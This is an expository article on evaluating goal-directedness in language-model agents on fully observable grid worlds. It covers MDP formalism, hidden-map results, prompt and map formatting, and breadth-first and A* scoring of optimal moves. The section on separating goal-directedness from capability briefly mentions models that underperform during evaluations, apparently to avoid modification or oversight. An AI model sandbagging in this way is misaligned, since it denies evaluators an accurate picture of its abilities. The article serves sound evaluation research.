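# Measuring goal-directedness in AI agents with fully observable grid worlds

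## Goal-directedness, capability and grid worlds

Goal-directedness is the extent to which an agent uses its capabilities towards a given goal. Researchers often study it in a grid world, a small map of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Some cells are open, some are walls and one is the goal. In several recent studies, the agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which reads the map as text and replies with a move.

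When an agent fails to reach the goal square, the failure alone does not show whether it was unable to find the way or did not fully try. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. In a lay summary of the paper, they explain that an agent may have the wrong objective, misunderstand its situation, or be unable to work out the right sequence of actions, and that these look very similar from the outside. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, add another possibility, that a model has the information it needs but fails to act on it.

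In a fully observable grid world, the agent sees the true map, its own position and the goal at every step, so an evaluator can compute the best move exactly and compare it with the agent's move.

### Goal-directedness and capability

The definition above follows *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), which describes goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Under this definition, an agent can be fully goal-directed and still fail. In the paper's example, an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks of unknown height. If it measures the blocks badly, it will pick the wrong ones, even though it may be doing its best with the skill it has. Likewise, an agent that loses track of walls on a large map may be using all its capabilities to reach the goal.

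Capability is what the agent can do when it fully applies itself, whether or not it does so in the task at hand. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a similar account, in which a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Harding and Sharadin keep the quotation marks because they do not want to assume that models are agents in any rich sense. They illustrate the difference between competence and performance with a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Similarly, factors such as the wording of the instructions can change a language model's results a good deal without changing the model.

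Success can also be misleading. Harding and Sharadin imagine the same man sorting vases by their condition, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. He sorts every vase correctly without showing any skill at detecting forgeries. The same can happen in a grid world. If the goal is in the top right corner of an open map, an agent that goes up until it hits a wall and then turns right will always reach it, without taking account of where the goal is.

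Safety researchers want to distinguish goal-directedness from capability because confusing them produces errors in both directions. An evaluator who mistakes unwillingness for inability will underrate what a system can do. Arghal and colleagues cite work on models that underperform during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. The evaluator may also mistake inability for indifference, and so dismiss a goal that the system would pursue effectively once it became more capable. Everitt and colleagues also regard excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI to use unsafe or unethical means to a longer-term end. They point out that acting ethically often means being only partially goal-directed, as when someone tries to make money but won't commit fraud to do it.

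Other authors define goal-directedness differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, treats goal-directed behaviour as a capacity to form, understand and pursue objectives, which makes it partly a matter of capability. For MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this outcome" predicts its behaviour. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always runs from it are both easy to predict on that hypothesis, and the measure gives them the same score. They acknowledge this and offer a way to change it.

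Everitt and colleagues object that measures of this kind equate goal-directedness with task performance and don't account for differences in capability. The mouse example supports this objection. A mouse that reached the cheese four times out of five would score lower than one that never missed, and its score would be the same whether it missed through clumsiness or indifference.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more basic worry about inferring goals from behaviour in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). They consider a grid with the cheese removed, where looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering at random. A loose behavioural definition would count any agent as directed towards anything beyond its influence. At the least, a test needs a goal that the agent's moves can bring closer.

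### The grid as a decision problem

The following map meets that condition. It has a 4 by 4 grid of open cells surrounded by walls. The agent (A) starts at the bottom left and the goal (G) is at the top right. The numbers along the edges give row and column, so the agent is at (4,1) and the goal at (1,4).

```
  0 1 2 3 4 5
0 # # # # # #
1 # _ _ _ G #
2 # _ _ _ _ #
3 # _ _ _ _ #
4 # A _ _ _ #
5 # # # # # #
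```

The agent has to move up three rows and right three columns, so the shortest paths take 6 steps. There are 20 such paths, one for each way of ordering these moves.

Researchers define "the best move" precisely by describing the grid as a Markov decision process (MDP), a decision problem in which the current state contains all the information needed for the next choice. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the textbook form as a tuple of states, actions, transitions, a reward and a discount. On the example map, these five items are as follows.

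- The states are the places where the agent can be, here the 16 open cells, counting the start and the goal. Position is enough because nothing else on the map changes. If the agent had to fetch a key for a locked door, the state would also have to record whether it was carrying the key.
- The actions are UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT.
- The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. In the grids of Arghal and colleagues chance plays no part: the agent moves to the neighbouring cell if that cell is open, and stays where it is if the way leads into a wall.
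- The reward is a number the agent receives for a transition. Arghal and colleagues include a reward in their tuple without giving it a value, but markovDP's *Gridworlds as MDPs*, a guide to a software package for the R language, sets up a maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no charge for the steps on the way.
- The discount, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards worth less. The markovDP maze uses 0.95.

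A short path beats a long one because of the last two items. Suppose the run ends at the goal and the first move's reward counts in full. Arriving on the sixth move is then worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, while arriving on the eighth is worth 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. With a discount of 1 and no penalty per step, an agent that wandered for forty moves before arriving would earn as much as one that went straight there, so an optimal path would not have to be the shortest. A penalty for each step would restore the preference for short paths, even with a discount of 1.

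### Policies and optimal moves

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, usually written π(a | s). Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's aim as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. On a grid with rewards like those above, an optimal policy is one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps. From the starting cell of the example, the four moves compare like this:

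| Move from (4,1) | Agent's next cell | Steps still needed | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP | (3,1) | 5 | yes |
| RIGHT | (4,2) | 5 | yes |
| DOWN | (4,1), blocked by the wall | 6 | no |
| LEFT | (4,1), blocked by the wall | 6 | no |

UP and RIGHT are equally good. Arghal and colleagues' optimal policy splits probability evenly among the best actions, so here UP and RIGHT each get one half. The same tie occurs in nine of the fifteen cells other than the goal. Only RIGHT is optimal along the top row, and only UP is optimal in the rightmost column.

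A corridor leaves no such choice:

```
# # # # # #
# A _ _ G #
# # # # # #
```

Here RIGHT is the only optimal move, so the optimal policy gives it probability 1. An agent choosing among the four actions at random would pick an optimal move half the time at the start of the open map, but only a quarter of the time in the corridor. A single correct step is weak evidence in either place, but six in a row on the open map are much stronger evidence, because a random agent would take them only about once in 200 attempts.

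A policy can depend on the whole history of a run. Ding notes that when the transitions and rewards depend only on the current state and action, and stay the same over time, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. An evaluator can therefore judge each move from the cell where the agent made it. An agent that reached (2,3) by a roundabout route should go up or right, just like one that went there directly.

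A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a run. Arghal and colleagues count a trajectory as successful if it ends at the goal, and otherwise stop it after a fixed maximum number of steps. A trajectory can succeed despite several wasted moves, or fail even though most of its moves were good.

### When part of the map is hidden

All of this assumes that the agent sees the true state. In Murphy's account, the general problem of acting on observations becomes an MDP when the observation reveals the state of the environment. If it does not, the problem is partially observable. Its formal model, the POMDP, also needs the set of observations the agent can receive and a function giving the probability of each observation, given the action just taken and the state it led to.

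Studies differ in how much they hide from the agent. In Luo and colleagues' grid, the agent observes only the four adjacent cells, though cells it has already seen stay in memory. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that doesn't know where it or the cheese is, and can only smell which direction the cheese is in.

Hiding cells makes a wrong move harder to interpret. Suppose the agent on the 4 by 4 map sees only adjacent cells, has gone up once and right once, and has not yet found the goal. Stepping down would be an error on the true map because it takes the agent away from the goal in the top right corner. But for all the agent knows, the goal might be further along the bottom row, so stepping down could be a reasonable way to look for it. To judge whether the move was a mistake, an evaluator has to work out what the agent had seen, what it remembered and how much exploring was worthwhile.

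### A language model as the agent

A language model only produces text, so a separate program has to run the grid. In Arghal and colleagues' set-up, the program writes the current map in characters much like those above and places it in a prompt, the text given to the model. The prompt also contains an explanation of the symbols, a list of the four actions and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model names one action, and may write out some reasoning first. The program then applies the transition rule, redraws the map and prompts the model again. If the model's first answer on the example map is UP, the next map has the A at (3,1).

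The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, it may answer UP one time and RIGHT another for the same map. Its policy is therefore a set of probabilities, which an evaluator can estimate by running the model several times.

What counts as "the agent" is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function and treat the prompt and the method of sampling words as background conditions. On that view, a run of bad moves directly shows only how the model performs under one particular prompt, and a better prompt might bring out a capability that the first one did not.

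### What an evaluator has to settle

Suppose, then, that the agent on the 4 by 4 map goes up three times, reaches the top left corner, and from there moves down and up again until the steps run out. The first three moves were optimal and the run failed. To explain it, an evaluator has to answer a series of questions:

1. What did the agent see? A full view of the map rules out hidden cells as the cause, and the evaluator needs to know which other explanations remain.
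2. Which grids should the agent face, how should the prompt present them, and how does one find the optimal moves on maps less simple than this one?
3. How should the moves be scored, when a failed run can contain good moves and a cell can have two right answers?
4. How well could this agent have done if it had fully applied itself?
5. Which goal was it pursuing? Three moves up fit the goal at the top right, but they would fit a preference for the top left corner equally well, and telling these apart means changing the map.
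6. Where did the agent's own internal picture of the grid place the goal and the walls? A move that is wrong on the true map may be right on a mistaken one.
7. If that picture was accurate, why did the agent still choose the wrong move?
8. How much do the answers establish about the agent's goals, on this map and away from it?

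## What showing the agent the whole grid removes, and what it leaves

On a partly hidden map, even an agent that is trying as hard as it can to reach the goal can make a bad move because it is still looking for the goal, has forgotten something it saw earlier, or is relying on a wrong guess. Arghal and colleagues showed their agent the whole grid to rule out such explanations, and also because language models had performed poorly when part of the map stayed hidden.

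### Searching, remembering and guessing in the fog

Here is the 4 by 4 map again, with an asterisk for each cell the agent has not yet seen. The agent knows the size of the room but sees only the four cells next to it. It started in the bottom left corner and has moved up twice, then right twice.

```
  0 1 2 3 4 5
0 # # # # # #
1 # _ _ _ * #
2 # _ _ A _ #
3 # _ _ _ * #
4 # _ _ * * #
5 # # # # # #
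```

The goal is still at (1,4), but the agent knows only that it is in one of the four hidden cells. Suppose the agent considers these cells equally likely and searches as efficiently as possible after its next move. It can then expect to need the following number of moves, counting the next one.

| Next move | Expected moves to the goal | On a shortest path on the true map? |
|---|---|---|
| RIGHT | 2.75 | yes |
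| DOWN | 2.75 | no |
| UP | 3.75 | yes |
| LEFT | 4.75 | no |

From (2,3), DOWN is as good a search move as RIGHT because each uncovers two hidden cells, while UP uncovers only one. But on the true map, UP is correct and DOWN is a mistake. When the agent can see the whole map, it has nothing to search for, so moving DOWN only takes it further from the goal.

Agents can also reasonably differ in how much they observe before they commit to a plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a text game in which the agent has to reach a coin without knowing how the rooms connect. Planners that observed each room on the way hardly ever made a failed attempt, while those that committed early failed more often but needed fewer calls to the model. Both differences grew on longer paths.

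Now suppose the agent on the 4 by 4 map goes down and then right, to (3,4). It has seen every cell except (1,4), so the goal must be there, and UP is the only sensible move. But the agent needs a record of what it has seen to work this out. If it can no longer see (4,3) and forgets that the cell was empty, the goal could be at either (4,3) or (1,4), each two steps away. Going down or left is then as reasonable as going up. On the fully visible map, the agent doesn't need this record, because every prompt shows all that matters for the next move.

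An agent with a perfect record can still fail to update its beliefs. At (2,3), three of the four hidden cells lie below the agent, so it has good reason to think the goal is in the lower half of the room. By (3,4), it has seen enough to rule that out. If it is slow to give up the idea, it will go down into a corner it can already see is empty. The open map removes this cause too, since the agent never has to guess where the goal is.

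Both problems appear in recent models. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) had agents view images of handwritten digits through a small movable window, which makes the task a search without walls. Gemini 3.7 Flash read 97% of two-digit images correctly when it could see them whole. With the window and its own free-form notes, it read 6% correctly, and 45.1% of its moves returned to places it had already looked at. When the researchers had it record what it saw by coordinates, like a map, repeat visits fell to 13.6% of moves and accuracy rose to 28%. Wrong beliefs were harder to correct. In 17 of 39 cases the researchers examined, the model misidentified a digit along the way, and in 15 of those the mistake remained in its final answer.

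Hidden information also makes the all-knowing optimal policy an unfair standard. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives exact figures for a simulated coding task with hidden variables. A controller that knew these variables needed 18.8 minutes per task, whereas Claude Opus 5, after reasoning about each move, needed 32.2. But a controller that tracked the variables' probabilities needed 27.9 minutes, and no available move would have revealed the remaining information. So about nine of the thirteen minutes separating Claude from the all-knowing controller were due to missing information, not poor choices. Another controller, which treated its most likely guess as certain, got stuck in loops and needed 239 minutes, so looping is not necessarily a sign that an agent lacks interest in the goal.

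### How language models do on hidden maps

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, compared a known goal with a hidden one. They placed GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 in an empty 5 by 5 grid and gave each model its coordinates and a log of its past moves. When the prompt also gave the location of the goal, the models reached it in 95 to 100% of episodes. When the goal was in a random cell that the prompt did not name, success fell to between 27 and 86%, depending on the model and the prompt. The models often returned to cells that the log showed they had already visited. Asking for a plan before each move raised GPT-4's success rate from 70 to 84% but lowered Gemini 1.0's from 68 to 27%.

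These models are now several generations old. The comparison would also be flawed with any other model, because the known goal was always in the top right corner, and a model could reach it just by tending to go up and right.

In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) tested nine models on three layouts of 19 by 21 cells. The map showed only the 5 by 5 area around the agent and any areas revealed earlier. Models favoured UP and RIGHT in all three layouts, and the weaker models did so most. Corners with walls above and to the right trapped them in loops that lasted from tens of steps to more than a hundred. Adding five example moves to the prompt generally weakened the preference for RIGHT, but it did not help every model. With the examples, Llama 3.3 70B reached the goal in 38% of runs on the easiest layout, down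 from 100%.

A habit like this could also distort results when the agent sees the whole grid. Arghal and colleagues checked for such effects by rotating and reflecting their fully visible grids, and found no significant change in GPT-OSS-20B's success or accuracy. This counts against a strong habit in that model. But if the goals already lay in all directions from the starting positions, a habit would have helped on some grids and hurt on others, and averaging the results could have hidden the effect.

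Before settling on the full view, Arghal and colleagues tried grids that the agent could only partly see. It could see up to three cells away, except where walls blocked the view, and cells stayed visible once it had seen them. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its path needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already found. Neither more reasoning effort nor showing the model its own earlier reasoning helped. The researchers found that its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step from the current cell. The larger GPT-OSS-120B seldom considered backtracking either. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. These findings come from reading through runs, without success rates, and the researchers dropped their planned experiments in this setting.

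Sandfuchs and colleagues report something that sounds like the opposite. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal in every run on all three layouts, where random moves succeeded 3 to 8% of the time. Their paths, however, were often much longer than necessary:

| Layout | Shortest path | GPT-5, average steps (without / with examples) | GPT-OSS-120B, average steps (without / with examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
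| Easy | 26 | 26 / 26 | 29 / 28 |
| Medium | 25 | 48 / 44 | 52 / 46 |
| Hard | 24 | 32 / 32 | 43 / 40 |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study looked at. Sandfuchs and colleagues allowed 400 steps, enough to recover from many detours. Arghal and colleagues stopped each run in their full-view tests at one and a half times the length of the shortest path. On the medium layout, that limit would be 37 steps, and the average run of either model would count as a failure. Someone reading those runs might well describe them as full of redundant backtracking.

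The tasks also differed. Sandfuchs and colleagues showed the goal and the cells around it from the start, so their agents had to find a route to the goal but didn't have to search for it. In the fogged grid that Arghal and colleagues illustrate, the goal is out of sight.

The third difference is how much history the prompt included. Arghal and colleagues supplied all past positions and moves together with the full conversation. Sandfuchs and colleagues supplied only the current map and the one before it, because longer histories had led to confusion and looping. Revealed cells stayed on the map in both studies, so the old maps lengthened the prompt but added almost no information. This may explain some of the trouble that Arghal and colleagues saw, but neither group reports a controlled comparison of long and short histories, so it is hard to say how much.

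Stronger models have since done better. Park, Kim and colleagues (*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, 2026) tested 13 models on hidden maps where the agent also had to discover a set of tasks and complete them in the right order. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. Across the models, success correlated strongly with how well they explored (R² = 0.947, using the logarithm of the exploration error) and hardly at all with how well they used what they had found (R² = 0.006).

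To get these figures, Park and colleagues had to count errors without an optimal policy. They first list the cells worth heading for, which are unvisited cells next to known ones and the locations of tasks that the agent is ready to complete. A move that brings the agent no closer to any of them is an error. When such cells lie on all sides, this rule can miss an agent that wanders back and forth forever, because each move brings it closer to one of them. So they also count the loops the agent has closed since it last made progress, and every use of a cell or a connection beyond the second. A move that increases this count is also an error. The method catches moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, but it can't identify the best move, which the evaluator can compute on an open map.

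Models still struggle with harder mazes. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026), the agent never sees a map and receives only messages, such as that a wall blocks the way. Some mazes have rivers that carry the agent along and pits that move it elsewhere. On 5-by-4 mazes with both rivers and pits, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. When the models could write notes to themselves before each move, these figures rose to 60% and 70%. There were only a few runs, but the improvement suggests that keeping track of what they had learned was a large part of the difficulty, since everything in the notes followed from the history the models already had.

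By the middle of 2026, the best models could navigate some hidden maps without fail, so poor performance was no longer much of a reason to avoid such maps. The moves are still hard to interpret, because even an agent that always succeeds will make some that look wrong on the true map but were sensible when it made them.

Showing the agent the whole grid also prevents researchers from testing whether it would make the effort to find things out. This is part of pursuing many goals, and Everitt and colleagues found that models' effort falls short most in gathering information. To test for it, researchers have to hide part of the world, as *Theory of Space* (2026) does in a benchmark where the agent's whole task is to explore and build an accurate picture of its surroundings.

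### The agent needs the rules and the goal as well

Seeing every cell does not help an agent much if it doesn't know what its actions do. For example, in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small video games, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, according to the technical report (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). But *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the agent isn't told in advance what the objects are, how its inputs affect them or what completes a level. The whole grid is visible in most levels, but *Memento 3* (2026) points out that in the final level of one game, fog covers everything outside the agent's surroundings.

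*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) follows an agent through the start of one of these games. The agent spent six turns reading the grid, then pressed a single key to find out which object it controlled. An orange and blue block moved up one tile, and a display elsewhere lost two cells. From this one move, the agent learned that it controlled the block and that the display showed the number of moves left. If up had been the wrong direction, an evaluator with a map of shortest paths would have marked this well-chosen experiment as an error.

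Agents can be quite good at this sort of discovery. *OPINE-World* (2026) reports a score of 78.4% for its own system and 85.1% for the best system in July 2026. The scale gives credit only for completed levels and deducts some for using more actions than people do. But even good agents still have to explore, which brings back the ambiguity that showing the whole map was meant to remove.

Arghal and colleagues cover most of this in their prompt. They give the agent the symbols, the actions and the goal, and tell it that the environment is fully observable, so it has no reason to suspect hidden cells. They don't tell it what happens when it walks into a wall, but an agent that follows the instruction to avoid walls never needs to know. By contrast, Luo and colleagues explain in their prompt how each action changes the coordinates, but most of the map starts out unknown to the agent.

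An agent can manage without seeing the whole grid. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) gives the example of a maze in which the agent observes only a signal for the best move in its current cell, yet does just as well as an agent that can see everything. But to provide that signal, the designer has already done the planning. Showing the agent the whole grid has the advantage of giving it all the information it needs while leaving it to work out the route.

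### Reading, planning and acting

An agent that is shown the whole grid can still make a wrong move because it misreads the map. A language model receives the map as a string of characters, so it has to work out which column a symbol is in. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an example in a text grid where a block of lava lies between the agent and the goal. In one run, the agent went down, moved right until it was past the lava and went up to the goal, taking 10 steps. In another, it tried the same route around the lava but turned up too early because it had miscounted its column, and the run ended with a penalty.

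Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, separated the possible causes by testing models step by step on fully visible boards. They asked the models what was in a marked cell, what its coordinates were, what a single move would do and where a series of moves would lead. The models also had to solve the boards, which were either mazes or levels of Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets.

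The strongest models had little trouble with mazes in text form. When they chose up to three moves at a time, GPT-6.1 solved 96.4% of the mazes and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved all of them. GPT-6.1 solved only 82.2% when it had to give the entire route in one answer. Zhang and colleagues attributed its remaining failures mainly to planning. Since these models can nearly always solve such mazes, inability is a less likely explanation when one of them fails on a similar map.

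Some smaller models failed at an earlier stage. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct solved only 14.2% of the text mazes, even with three moves at a time. It gave the right coordinates for a cell 82.5% of the time, but predicted the result of a single move correctly in only 39.7% of cases, when guessing would have got a third of them right. On Sokoban, three of the four models with this problem could not apply the rules to a board they had to read for themselves, but applied them correctly 89 to 98% of the time when the researchers told them what was in the two cells ahead.

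Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, struggled mainly with reading images. It solved 48.9% of mazes in a single answer when they were given as text, but only 13.8% when they were given as pictures. The researchers then trained only the part of the model that processes images, using questions about reading Sokoban boards. Its success on pictures of mazes rose to 67.1%, although the training had not included any mazes. This is good evidence that misreading caused many of the earlier failures, and that someone measuring only success would have blamed them on the model's navigation.

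A model can have the true map in its prompt without having an accurate internal representation of it. Arghal and colleagues could recover only a coarse map from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. Luo and colleagues found that even correct information does not always lead to the right move.

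## Building the grids, the prompt and the optimal policy

Arghal and colleagues built their grids in MiniGrid, a software package for small grid tasks. Farama Foundation's *Wrapper*, a page of the package's documentation, explains that the agent receives only a 7 by 7 area of the map by default, which would not have given it a full view. Another page, Farama Foundation's *Action Bonus*, describes an add-on that supplies the whole grid. On an 11 by 11 map, the agent then receives 121 cells rather than 49.

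The actions need changing too. Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms* documents a task in which the agent turns left, turns right or moves forward. Arghal and colleagues let the agent move up, down, left or right without turning first, so 20 routes tie at six steps on the open 4 by 4 map. If the agent had to turn and started out facing right, it would need seven actions to go along the bottom row and up the last column, and at least eight for any other route. Only the first route would then be optimal, and the state would have to record which way the agent was facing.

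### Choosing the grids

The study used square grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 cells, including the outer wall, so the smallest grid has 25 cells inside the wall and the largest has 169. For each size, the researchers set the obstacle density to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, where 0 is an open room and 1 is a maze without circular paths. They generated 10 random grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and ran the agent 10 times on each grid, for a total of 300 grids and 3,000 runs.

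Grid size and wall density make the task harder in different ways. A larger grid has more symbols to read and usually longer routes. In an open room, any move towards the goal's row or column is correct, however large the room is. Walls can force the agent to move away from the goal first, and in a maze without circular paths only one move is correct in each cell. Walls also tend to lengthen the shortest path, so an evaluator has to record its length for every grid to separate the effect of distance from that of density.

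Walls placed at random can cut the goal off from the agent. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided this with *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy et al., 2025), a library that generates solved mazes and converts them between formats. They first carve a maze with exactly one route between any two cells, then open more passages at random to create loops. However, they put the start and the goal at opposite corners, so an agent that habitually moves in certain directions can appear skilled. In the grid that Arghal and colleagues illustrate, neither the start nor the goal is in a corner.

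### Settings for the model

Arghal and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to 0.7. At a temperature of 0, the ten runs on a grid would be nearly identical. They estimated the agent's policy by counting how often it chose each move in a cell. The probability that the model assigns to a word such as UP would not work as an estimate, because the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, and the probability of that move is then close to 1.

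Ten runs give only a rough estimate. An agent equally likely to move UP or RIGHT at the start of the open map would split its ten first moves 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Cells off the usual route get fewer visits, and some get none. More runs would sharpen the estimate for these grids, but testing whether a result holds for other layouts would require more grids.

The researchers also set GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort to low, because the model would not finish reasoning on large or dense grids even with a limit of 10,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). At this setting, the model reasons more briefly because it was trained to, not because its reasoning is cut off. The results therefore describe the model at low effort, and a mistake in a hard maze doesn't necessarily show the limit of its capability.

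### Writing the map as text

Spaces separate the symbols on the printed map, and each cell is exactly one token. Without spaces, the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, can merge neighbouring cells. Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, found that OpenAI's tokenizer could turn as many as 32 dots into a single token, though it often split shorter runs in two. Two rows of the same length can then have different numbers of tokens, which makes it harder to tell which cell lies above which.

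Merging does not always hurt performance, though. When Bai and colleagues asked four models which quarter of a grid contained an X, the models did better without spaces. The researchers suggest that merged rows left less to count and made the X stand out. But that task needed only a rough position, whereas an agent in a maze has to know whether a wall is in this column or the next. *CharBench* (2025), which tests how well models count and locate characters in words, found that other properties were more closely related to the models' results than tokenization was, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming tokens. Giving each cell its own token is a sensible precaution, but an evaluator still has to check that the model reads the map correctly.

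The format of the map can greatly affect how well a model solves a maze. Li and colleagues gave models the same mazes either as a drawn grid or as a list of connected cells. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5 by 5 mazes from the list but only 34% from the drawing. The list shows directly which moves are possible, while a model has to work this out from the drawing. Their drawings also put quotation marks around every symbol and a comma after it, so the gap might be smaller with Arghal and colleagues' simpler layout. *AlphaMaze* (2025) instead uses special tokens for each cell's coordinates and the walls around it.

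The list is a good choice for an evaluator interested only in planning. A drawn map tests the model's ability to read the grid as well as plan, so it suits a study that also examines the model's internal representation of the grid.

### The prompt

Arghal and colleagues' prompt gives the legend, the actions and the objective. It also explains the row and column numbers with a small example, in which the goal is at (1,3) and the agent at (2,1), so it is clear that the row comes first. The prompt ends with the current grid. The instruction to use as few steps as possible makes the shortest path a fair standard.

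The model must answer in JSON, a common data format, and the prompt includes a template. The template has a comma after its only entry, which strict JSON does not allow. The program that reads the answers must therefore accept this comma, or it will reject answers that copy the template exactly, even when the move is good.

### Planning again at every move

The prompt contains the current grid but no record of earlier moves, so the agent plans each move from scratch and cannot tell whether it has been in a cell before. In an earlier post, *Introducing Project Telos*, Arghal and colleagues asked a model for its move at every cell of a grid and drew the answers as arrows. On one grid, the arrows in two neighbouring cells pointed at each other, so an agent following them would have gone back and forth forever. Another grid had several errors of this kind, and some of its arrows pointed into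 walls. The researchers saw such patterns across many grids and trials.

Replanning at each step does no harm to an agent that plans well. After one step along either of two equally short routes, turning back to take the other would add two steps, so the agent has no reason to switch. But an agent that misjudges distances may start left around a wall, decide at the next step that the right-hand route is shorter, and turn back. Because its answers vary from one attempt to the next, it may by chance stop going back and forth.

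Asking about every square also shows what the agent would do in places it seldom reaches. The full runs that Arghal and colleagues used in the later study give more answers for the squares the agent visits.

### Finding every optimal move

One way to find the optimal moves is to number the cells by their distance from the goal. Here is the 4 by 4 map with a wall added at (2,4), just below the goal:

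```
  0 1 2 3 4 5
0 # # # # # #
1 # _ _ _ G #
2 # _ _ _ # #
3 # _ _ _ _ #
4 # A _ _ _ #
5 # # # # # #
```

The numbering, known as a breadth-first search, works outwards from the goal.

1. Write 0 on the goal.
2. Write 1 on each open cell next to the goal. Because of the wall, this is only (1,3).
3. Write 2 on each open cell that has no number yet and is next to a 1. Continue with 3, 4 and so on until there are no more cells to number.

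The result is a distance map:

```
  0 1 2 3 4 5
0 # # # # # #
1 # 3 2 1 0 #
2 # 4 3 2 # #
3 # 5 4 3 4 #
4 # 6 5 4 5 #
5 # # # # # #
```

If the agent's cell had no number at the end, the agent could not reach the goal and the evaluator would have to discard the grid.

A move is optimal if it leads to a lower number. At the start, UP and RIGHT both lead to a 5, so both are still optimal. At (4,3), only UP is optimal, although RIGHT was too before the wall was added. At (3,4), the goal is two rows up, but the only optimal move is LEFT, out of the goal's column. A scoring rule that rewarded only moves towards the goal would count LEFT as a mistake. The new wall leaves the shortest path at 6 steps but reduces the number of shortest paths from 20 to 10.

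Arghal and colleagues used A*, a search that usually starts from the agent's cell. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of steps so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it continues from the cell with the lowest total. The estimate is the Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal. It ignores walls, so it can be too low. At (3,4), for example, it is 2, while the true distance is 4. It can't be too high, because each move changes the row or column by only one, and this guarantees that A* finds a shortest path.

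A* can be faster because it may leave much of the map unexplored. On grids with at most 169 cells inside the walls, the time saved hardly matters, and a single distance map covers every starting cell. A basic A* search also returns just one path. If that path began with UP, an evaluator who accepted only its moves would wrongly mark RIGHT as a mistake at the start of the example. To find all the optimal moves with A*, the evaluator can run it from each neighbouring cell and compare the distances.

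Li and colleagues' scoring has this problem. They count a path as correct only if it exactly matches the stored solution, although their mazes contain loops and several viable paths. Some of the answers they count as failures may therefore have been valid, and even as short as the stored solution.

### How many mistakes the step limit allows

Arghal and colleagues chose their limit of one and a half times the shortest path to filter out cases where the agent got stuck moving back and forth. In the key and door variants, they used a fixed limit of 30 steps.

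We can use the distance map to work out how many mistakes the first rule allows. If the cells were coloured like a chessboard, every move into an open cell would take the agent to a cell of the other colour. Cells of one colour are an even distance from the goal and cells of the other are an odd distance, so every such move takes the agent either one step closer or one step further away. A step away adds two moves to the total, one to take it and one to make up for it. Bumping into a wall adds one, because the agent stays where it is.

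With a 6-step path, the limit is 9 and the agent has 3 moves to spare. It can afford one step away and one bump, or three bumps, but not two steps away. Other lengths allow more or less room:

| Shortest path | Step limit | Moves to spare | Most steps away, without bumps | Most bumps, without steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

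Under this rule, a single step in the wrong direction can make a run fail when the path is short. Rounding also matters when the path length is odd. A 5-step path has a limit of 7.5, which allows one step away if rounded down to 7, and a bump as well if rounded up to 8.

On longer paths, an agent whose only mistakes are steps away from the goal can still reach it if up to a sixth of its moves are wrong. If its only mistakes are bumping into walls, up to a third can be wrong. Two agents that make the same number of mistakes can therefore have quite different success rates.

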